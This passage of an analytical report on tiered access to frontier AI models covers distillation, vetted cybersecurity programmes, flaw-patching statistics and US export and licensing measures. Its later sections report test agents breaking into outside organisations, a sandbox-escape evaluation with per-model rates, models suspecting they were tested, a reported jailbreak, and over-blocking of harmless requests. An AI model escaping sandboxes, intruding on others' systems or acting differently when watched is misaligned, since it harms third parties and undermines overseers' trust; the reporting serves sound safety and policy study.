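If only some developers held back, they would lose customers and gain only a little time, because rivals would distill the best model still available, as Moonshot did when it turned to Google and Meta. Lambert thinks a company that considers distillation an extreme risk could keep its models inside its own products, but he doesn't expect any leading lab to stop selling direct access. Anthropic says it has already turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, but refusing suspicious customers costs a company much less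 than giving up most of its honest ones.

### What four or nine months could buy

Suppose a developer gives defenders a new model one month after finishing it and releases it to the public two months later. If an open-weight model matches it four months after the public release, defenders will have had it for six months before anyone can run an equally capable model without safeguards. If the open-weight model takes nine months instead of four, they will have had it for eleven.

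A six-month lag is useful in cybersecurity because software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks. Hospitals and water utilities take longer to install the repairs, so the additional five months would probably help them most. The repairs also have to continue, because new models arrive before the lag on earlier ones ends. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and each new model may find flaws that the previous one missed.

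Either delay would also give evaluators time to test the model and warn governments about what open-weight models will soon be able to do. Amodei expects biological defences to take years, so even a nine-month delay would only postpone the biological danger.

When the delay ends, the public may get the ability without the original model's protections. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US government assessment called its successor, GLM-5.3, the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date and found that it could build complete working attacks. A regulator planning around a four-month lag would have to assume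 that an attacker could run such a model privately by the fifth month.

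## What restricted access achieved in 2026 and where it failed

A lag of a few months protects people only if defenders get the stronger model early and repair their systems before attackers catch up. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders this head start. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. So did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

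### One model, several sets of permissions

At the launch, Anthropic said it didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but hoped to offer models of the same class once it could block their most dangerous outputs. Two months later, on 9 June, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Claude Fable 5 was going on general release. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, describes Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 as identical apart from Fable's limits. A US government order soon interrupted access to both, but Anthropic kept the two-tier arrangement and released version 5.2 of each on 9 November.

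Fable users get the model's full capabilities for most requests. Classifiers block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing working attacks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that an older model answers the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic therefore gives the public a weaker model only in these two fields, and only when a request looks risky.

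OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February with automated identity checks. In April it added further tiers for people willing to prove that they defend systems for a living, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme now belongs to a product line called Daybreak. By the end of November, the two companies' tiers looked like this:

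| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Fable, Opus and Sonnet with full safeguards | GPT-6 Astra and other general models with standard safeguards |
| First vetted tier | Defense Access: incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Daybreak Blue: similar work, with fewer refusals on some models but usually not on Astra |
| Second vetted tier | Red Team Access: authorised practice attacks, for organisations only | Daybreak Red: fewer refusals on Astra, plus the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber, for organisations only |
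| Smallest group | Specialized Access: tests of power grids, flight systems and the like | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval on top of Red |

OpenAI's scheme reverses part of the small-model proposal by giving the public the general-purpose frontier model and restricting the models built for one field. This makes sense if the danger lies in the field, and it is another reason not to assume that "domain-specific" means safe.

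Ordinary users can still do some security work with public models. The programmer with the broken checkout page could ask one of Anthropic's public models to find and fix flaws in her own source code. If she wanted the model to attack her live shop to see what a thief could reach, she would need Red Team Access, which Anthropic intends for professional testing teams. But Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the public models' safeguards are conservative and "block most cyber work".

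Some of that blocking was probably unnecessary. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the requests Fable 5.1 blocked were harmless.

### How the companies vet people

Anthropic opened its three tiers on 6 October, merging Glasswing with an older programme for security professionals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that security teams at businesses, universities and public bodies can apply for Defense Access, as can small security firms, maintainers of open-source software and individuals with a record of reporting flaws. Anthropic aims to answer these applicants within days, while Red Team applications can take weeks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access.

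The checks get stricter with each tier. Defense Access requires proof of identity and a subscription, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Red Team Access also requires company verification, controlled credentials and a phishing-resistant login. Anthropic keeps customers' Mythos requests for 30 days by default to look for misuse, although some approved customers are exempt.

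Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must be adults with a paid plan. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check and the sort of "know-your-customer" screening that banks use. OpenAI also requires a physical security key and gave existing members until 1 October to register one.

These keys address the risk, present in any vetted tier, that somebody else may get into an approved account. Reports of unauthorised access to Mythos in 2026 made this a practical concern. A physical key makes a stolen password much less useful, but it doesn't stop an approved user from breaking the rules. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that identity checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside the company's other safeguards.

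Anthropic tested how well its tiers separate users by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multistage cyberattack. It ran each of the ten challenges five times.

| Safeguards | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

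The Red Team result, about 68%, equals what the model achieves without safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The filters distinguish between tiers when the task is an open attack. But CyScenarioBench measures a model's skill at attacking, and a real criminal would also try to disguise the request or split it into innocent-looking pieces. The four successes under Defense Access show that a tier meant for defensive work lets some attacks through.

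### Why the public model stayed at full size

Anthropic says it built Fable to release Mythos-level ability widely while limiting it in risky areas. The alternative, a smaller or older public model, would have been much less capable for ordinary users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, while Opus 5.5, the company's next-strongest model, scored 21.3%. On FrontierCode, a difficult programming test, the scores were 49.1% and 45.5%. The loss would vary by task, but few paying customers would choose the weaker model.

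Making the model smaller would also be an imprecise way to remove the danger, because it would probably weaken the model's programming along with its hacking. A filter can treat the two differently, at least when requests are clear. The company can loosen the filter for a hospital's security team, or correct it after complaints, without any retraining. It can also sell the same model to everyone. After the free credits, Mythos Preview cost its small group of participants $25 per million input tokens, while Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost $8.

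The drawback of general release is that safety depends on the filters. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 known software flaws. Opus 5.5, which is on general release, found 81.3% of them with its safeguards turned off. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, found 78.3%. So by the autumn, anyone could use a model slightly better at this than an earlier restricted one, and only its safeguards prevented criminals from using that ability. A small model wouldn't need such reliable filters, because someone who got past them would have a less capable model.

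### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Within about six weeks of restricted access, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws (those of high or critical severity). By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, and by October Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. The partners' figure comes from only 33 reports, and the organisations sorted their findings differently. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but this is an extrapolation.

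Far fewer flaws have been repaired than found. Punto Informatico reports more than 9,300 patches released by early October, or about 7% of the number of flaws found. This may understate repairs, because one patch can fix several flaws and companies often fix their own products quietly. Repairs are the most important part of the programme and the hardest to judge because, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft or Cisco repair in their own software.

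Mozilla is one partner with a clear public result. It found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. A Mozilla engineer said in November that each round of work with Claude had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". But he said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures, so even Mozilla still has flaws to find.

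Open-source software is easier to track because Anthropic publishes a running count on a dashboard. The May figures below come from a copy of the dashboard's text that a reader posted to a mailing list run by Openwall (2026), and the later figures come from Anthropic's page.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
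| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

A suspected flaw goes through several stages before it is counted in this table. Claude had flagged 37,966 by November. Six outside security firms, which check suspected flaws by trying to reproduce them, had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 to be real. Only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had gone to the software's maintainers. Some of the rest duplicated bugs already reported, and some were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the staff to report them. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 without an outside check. That left roughly 28,000 suspected flaws that the firms hadn't reviewed and the maintainers hadn't received.

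Maintainers, many of them volunteers, are the next bottleneck. Some asked Anthropic as early as May to slow down. They were also receiving many other reports. In October and November, the US government's database of software flaws gained more than 17,000 entries a month, about four times the 2025 average. Incorrect reports waste maintainers' limited time. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service.

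Anthropic's summary counts 629 patches for the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers, which is the 12% in the table. That is a poor rate after seven months, even allowing for reports that had arrived only recently. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, gives a harsher summary of 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Both numbers come from Anthropic, but comparing them is misleading because most of the 37,966 findings had never reached a maintainer. The 217 also covers only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629, from the same date, includes every patch the company knows of.

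How quickly flaws get patched seems to depend less on the strength of the model than on who owns the code. In May, Anthropic reported that companies had used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At that point, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference to the companies mostly repairing their own software, which they could do without waiting for anyone else.

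Whichever model finds a flaw, a few months' warning helps a well-run hosting company far more than the owner of a neglected server, because a patch does nothing until someone installs it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked almost 88,000 websites after the makers of PHP, a language that runs much of the web, fixed a serious flaw on 21 October. Where a hosting company installed updates for its customers, 96% of the sites were running a fixed version within two days. Where owners had to install updates themselves, 13% were doing so within two days and 23% after two weeks. Five days after the fix, the US cybersecurity agency listed the flaw as one that attackers were using. IPinfo, which sells internet data, couldn't see every kind of repair, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

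Anthropic (2026) reached a similar verdict on its own programme, admitting that Glasswing hadn't yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". On 8 October, the company announced free scans for open-source projects and on-site engineers for power and water systems.

### How long the head start lasted

Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing, and many of the first partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. The partners kept their advantage after Fable's release because its filters were meant to stop the public from using the same capabilities. That advantage ends when attackers can use an equally capable model without working safeguards.

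Nobody can say precisely when other models will have Mythos's abilities. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports that in early June the company expected such abilities to become more common within six to twelve months. That would give the original members a lead of eight to fourteen months from the April announcement. The UK AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, which would shorten the lead and bring a rival between August and November. But the institute's estimate may not apply to Mythos, which was well ahead of the models on general sale at the time.

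Other people may be finding the same flaws. In September, VulnCheck counted two entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, and by November there were 1,654. A duplicate may be a flaw that somebody else reported first, in which case defenders were losing their exclusive knowledge of it. It may also be an old entry that Anthropic had only just sorted, or a bug that Claude found twice, so the increase doesn't measure how quickly rivals caught up. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, doubts that Mythos was ahead at all.

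Most organisations couldn't use all the time that restricted access gave them, however long it was. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. They expected attackers with AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could repair them.

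### Defenders who had to wait

Anthropic chose its first partners partly for reach, since a repair to Windows or Firefox protects everyone who installs it. This was a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it left most of the organisations under attack without direct access. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 members from more than fifteen countries, which had by then missed two months of early warning. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* says that many of the new members worked in energy, water and healthcare, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also gained access.

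Smaller defenders waited longer for Mythos. Until October, a vetted security firm outside Glasswing could get Opus and Sonnet with fewer restrictions, but not Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a partial solution introduced in August. Any business on the Enterprise plan could run Mythos inside Claude Security, a product that scans the customer's code for flaws and suggests patches. The customer gets the stronger model's results but can't direct it at somebody else's network. This is a promising way to help a hospital that would never pass a security review of its own, provided it can afford the plan.

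Companies also make mistakes when vetting users. A researcher at a large company wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that OpenAI had refused him even though he had passed its identity check, while Anthropic had approved him at once. One complaint is weak evidence, but OpenAI has since acknowledged a technical error in its verification of individuals. It removed access from the affected accounts and told their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

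People whom OpenAI turns down have little recourse. Its support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. The programme isn't available in every region, and individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red at all. RUSI's questions about published criteria and appeals therefore already apply to this programme. Honest researchers can't correct an error if nobody tells them what it was, though a company may have good reasons to hide its checks from fraudsters.

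### Was restriction a marketing campaign?

Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" after Anthropic's May report. He denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and accused journalists of repeating the company's claims. He also objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

The timing of Fable 5's release gives sceptics some support. On 22 May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos. In early June it still described robust safeguards as an unsolved problem for the industry, and Fable 5 came out a week later. Anthropic had said in May that it expected better safeguards soon, so it may simply have finished them. But customers had also spent two months hearing that the model was too dangerous to sell, which was strong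 advertising for it.

Schneier's claim about ability is harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks from start to finish. Mozilla's results also came from real software. Other models find many flaws too, as Anthropic itself says, and AISLE's experiments suggest that small models can recognise some of the same bugs when someone shows them where to look. Mythos was probably better at finding and exploiting difficult flaws, but other models may still be good enough for much of the routine work.

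Anthropic partly addresses the secrecy problem by publishing a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, since publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. A hash is a code computed from the details that can't be used to recover them. When Anthropic later reveals the flaw, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the details haven't changed. By November the company's public ledger held 7,349 hashes, about a fifth of the 37,966 suspected flaws. A hash can't show that a hidden flaw is serious, or even real, so readers still have to trust the company about most of the total.

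VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. These numbers are small for a programme that promised to reshape cybersecurity. But the low count of exploited flaws could mean that the flaws were minor, or that defenders fixed them first, which was the programme's purpose.

Anthropic's restriction worked both as publicity and as a precaution, since it brought the company attention and large customers while giving Mozilla time to repair Firefox. But a company can profit from declaring a model too dangerous to release and profit again from reversing that decision, which is a reason to want outsiders to judge the danger.

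### Break-ins during the developers' own tests

All of this vetting applied to customers. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations, also during tests. No customer had requested these attacks, so identity checks and Fable's filters could not have prevented them.

This result complicates the case for a public tier of small models. The proposal assumes that a frontier model is safest with its developer, but here the harm came from the developers' side and fell on organisations that hadn't agreed to take part. Hugging Face also found that the safeguards on frontier models hindered its investigation. Limiting the public to weaker models would not have made the agents any less capable, and it would have left their target with worse tools.

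The incidents support METR's warning about harm before release, but they don't show that a wider release would have been safer. A model that breaks out of a test might also exceed a customer's instructions, and there would be many more customers than tests. The incidents also don't show that the models were seeking power or working against their developers over the long term. An agent that pursues a narrow goal with poor judgement can also end up inside somebody else's network if its test is badly isolated. Nobody can estimate the probability of such incidents from four victims without knowing how many similar tests ended harmlessly.

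Anthropic has published one measurement of this kind of behaviour. Developers usually run risky tests in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model from affecting anything outside it. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and built more than 1,800 test scenarios in it, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. It then counted how often each model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox.

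| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The improvement is large, but the model Anthropic gave its most trusted partners in June performed worst of the five on this test. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models to escape, so the rates don't predict how often they would do so in ordinary use. The low figure for Mythos 5.2 is also less reassuring because a model that avoids escaping when it detects a test may act differently elsewhere. Help Net Security reports that the two 5.2 models voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

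### Watching the developers and guarding the weights

Two remedies apply to developers. One is embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company and see its models while it is still training and using them. They could question a badly isolated test before it began, or notice months before release that a model had started to ignore its limits. Their value would depend on what the company let them see and whether they could publish it. An evaluator who needed the company's permission to speak would be in the same position as the vetted researchers who worry about losing access.

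By December, Anthropic's documented practice for its newest models was closer to ordinary outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic says it also monitors models during training and reviews records of their internal use. The outside testing and the internal checks are both useful, but testing a nearly finished model doesn't cover the months when staff were already using it, and the internal checks rely on the company to review itself.

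Better security for model weights protects against theft. It matters more when the public and restricted models are the same underlying model than when the public model is a small one, because a thief who copied the public model would gain more capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. If those safeguards are separate from the weights, as its classifiers appear to be, a thief who copied Fable's weights would have most of Mythos's capabilities and could run the model without the classifiers.

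Outsiders can't easily judge how well the companies guard their weights, because a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. Guarding the weights also wouldn't have stopped the July break-in, in which a model reached someone else's systems during a test without being stolen. Preventing that would have required better isolation of the tests and someone with the authority to stop them.

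## Laws and rules that could enforce access tiers

A government that wants authority over such tests, or over who may use a model, has to write a rule and decide what triggers it. Legislators have mostly chosen the amount of compute used in training. In June 2026 the US government chose hacking ability, judged by a classified test, and ten days later it restricted two models by name. The choice of trigger matters a lot for distilled models, which can be strong even if training them didn't take much compute.

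### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

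A company that meets all these duties can still offer a frontier model to everybody or publish its weights. However, RUSI points to Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, which let the Commission's AI Office demand documents, evaluate a model and bring in independent experts. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine one that refuses. The Commission therefore has statutory power over access, but would have to use it case by case.

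### How little distillation adds to the count

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out the corrections to the weights. DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-parameter student began as a Qwen model that Alibaba had trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which gives

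$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is about a third of the EU threshold and less than 4% of the American ones. One pass through DeepSeek's four billion tokens of worked answers adds about $7.7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or 0.02%, and even three passes would add less than 0.1%. So the step that turned an ordinary Qwen model into one with 91% of R1's score on AIME barely changes the compute total.

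EU rules count more than the student's own training. The Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities whose computation counts, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines follow them. For this student it makes no practical difference:

| What the count includes | Running total (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | $3.456 \times 10^{24}$ | 34.6% |
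| Plus distillation on 4 billion tokens | $3.457 \times 10^{24}$ | 34.6% |
| Plus writing the answers, if R1 wrote ten for each one kept | $3.460 \times 10^{24}$ | 34.6% |
| Plus the teacher's own pretraining | $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 67% |

The last row also counts the teacher's training, using the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained R1's base model. The recital doesn't mention the teacher's training, but Aguirre would count it. The student stays under the EU threshold even when R1's training is included, but a teacher trained with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would put every student over every threshold, however weak the student was. Aguirre's rule would therefore apply to strong students and also to the homework helper that supporters of tiered access want to give away.

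The Commission's guidelines create another gap. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's distillation used about one part in 4,500. However, the Commission can designate a model below the systemic-risk threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. It could therefore regulate a capable distilled model if somebody noticed the model and made the case for designating it.

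New York's legislature tried to close the gap in a bill it passed in June 2025. The bill covered models trained on more than $10^{26}$ FLOP at a cost above $100 million, as well as any model a developer distilled from one of them, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. That minimum would have exempted many distilled models. Upadhyay and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter analog, at $92,759, would have been far below it. A 32-billion-parameter distilled model would have been a close call. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, training the base model costs about $4.9 million and the distillation step costs about $1,000. Whether the law applied could have depended on which cost a regulator counted.

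The 2025 bill also prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which goes well beyond requiring reports. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, so the 2025 wording is a poor guide to what developers must do in 2027. The distillation clause is more useful as a draft for other legislatures than as a statement of New York law.

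### The voluntary order of 2 June

The US government had no threshold of its own when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells the director of the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and help officials choose those partners. The order also directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help defenders of the sort that Glasswing reached late, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to such models where appropriate.

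A test of ability could in principle catch a small distilled model that hacks unusually well. This test counts only cyber abilities, so it would miss a protein design model. Developers also cannot work out in advance whether a model will be covered, as they can with a compute threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

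The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or permits. That limit applies only to that section, and a later section preserves every agency's existing legal powers, so the statement reassured companies more than it should have. The Commerce Department used one of those existing powers ten days later.

### How an export rule took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

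The government has not published its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that worked on Fable. As far as Anthropic could tell, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites more alarming press reports that another US company warned officials that researchers could reach the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including writing working attacks.

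Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had reviewed an analysis of the Fable research by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He told reporters that he found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, according to the Los Angeles Times. He now works for an AI security company, so he isn't disinterested either. Outsiders can't settle the point without the government's evidence.

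The legal basis was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was new. According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

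Mayer Brown finds weak points in both. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a customer use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. And the rule about military intelligence names particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners regardless of nationality or occupation. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also reports doubts about whether a law on transferring technology can govern its use alone.

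Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Before the case could settle much, the government retreated in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the government credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a promise to work on standards for releases. Fable 5, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5, remained unavailable to everyone for four more days.

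The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. No court had ruled on whether the controls were lawful, so the rights of the next company to receive such a letter remain unclear.

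The directive is mixed evidence for a small-model tier. It illustrates the weakness of safeguarded versions compared with small models, since a single reported jailbreak alarmed the government about a model that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But Anthropic says that no provider can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and if one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, hardly any strong model could stay on sale. A government that reasons this way would end up with the strict proposal without having debated it.

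### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI received a request rather than a letter: the White House's cyber and science offices asked it to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch. The preview began on 26 June with the group of about 20 customers described earlier.

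It lasted less than two weeks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had approval, and the company announced that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July. A White House official denied any such approval, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

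No statute obliged OpenAI to wait, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's models off the market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a program can't be voluntary when refusal might bring the same treatment. It says a president could use unpublished criteria to, for example, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the think tank's stronger point is that nobody outside could tell if it did. It also accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

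According to RUSI, each company negotiates alone when there is no common standard, and a company already in a dispute with the government has little leverage to refuse. Anthropic was in that position because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

### The unpublished August framework

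The administration finalised its voluntary framework at the start of August. More than a month later it still hadn't released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders know about it from people who attended briefings.

They told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, be state of the art and pose a national security risk. The framework reportedly doesn't define the last two terms. It leaves out open models and adds that nothing in it should restrict them after release. During the 30-day review, the models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees" would have limited access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) doesn't make clear whether these are the government's employees or the developer's. Limiting the developer's own staff would partly address the worry that companies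 use models internally long before the public sees them, while limiting only government testers would be an ordinary precaution against leaks.

Because the framework leaves out open models, it is a weak way to enforce access tiers. A closed American model might face a review that the open-weight GLM-5.3 would not, even if the two were equally good at hacking. The exemption also gives companies a reason to publish their weights, which cannot be reversed, because they could avoid review by doing so. Few leading laboratories would give up their income from a flagship model to avoid review, but a smaller competitor might.

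Officials seem to have recognized part of the problem, since Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that they told companies they were considering extending the review to open-weight models. Smaller and open-source laboratories dislike the current version too. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes their fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". That could happen even if the review never stopped a release.

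A second voluntary agreement followed on 29 September, when six technology companies signed a one-page accord with the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight among the accord's commitments. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and should stop models from gaining unintended access to other systems, as happened in July. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027. The accord covers how companies run their models but lets them decide who may use them.

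### Licences that depend on what a model can do

A licensing law would replace these requests with a legal duty. Before releasing a model above some level of ability, a developer would have to submit it for testing, and the regulator could refuse the release, allow only hosted access, or limit the model to vetted users. This is the only legal tool that matches Toh and Jain's scheme, because the regulator could assign a distilled model to a tier based on its test results, regardless of its size or the model it was distilled from.

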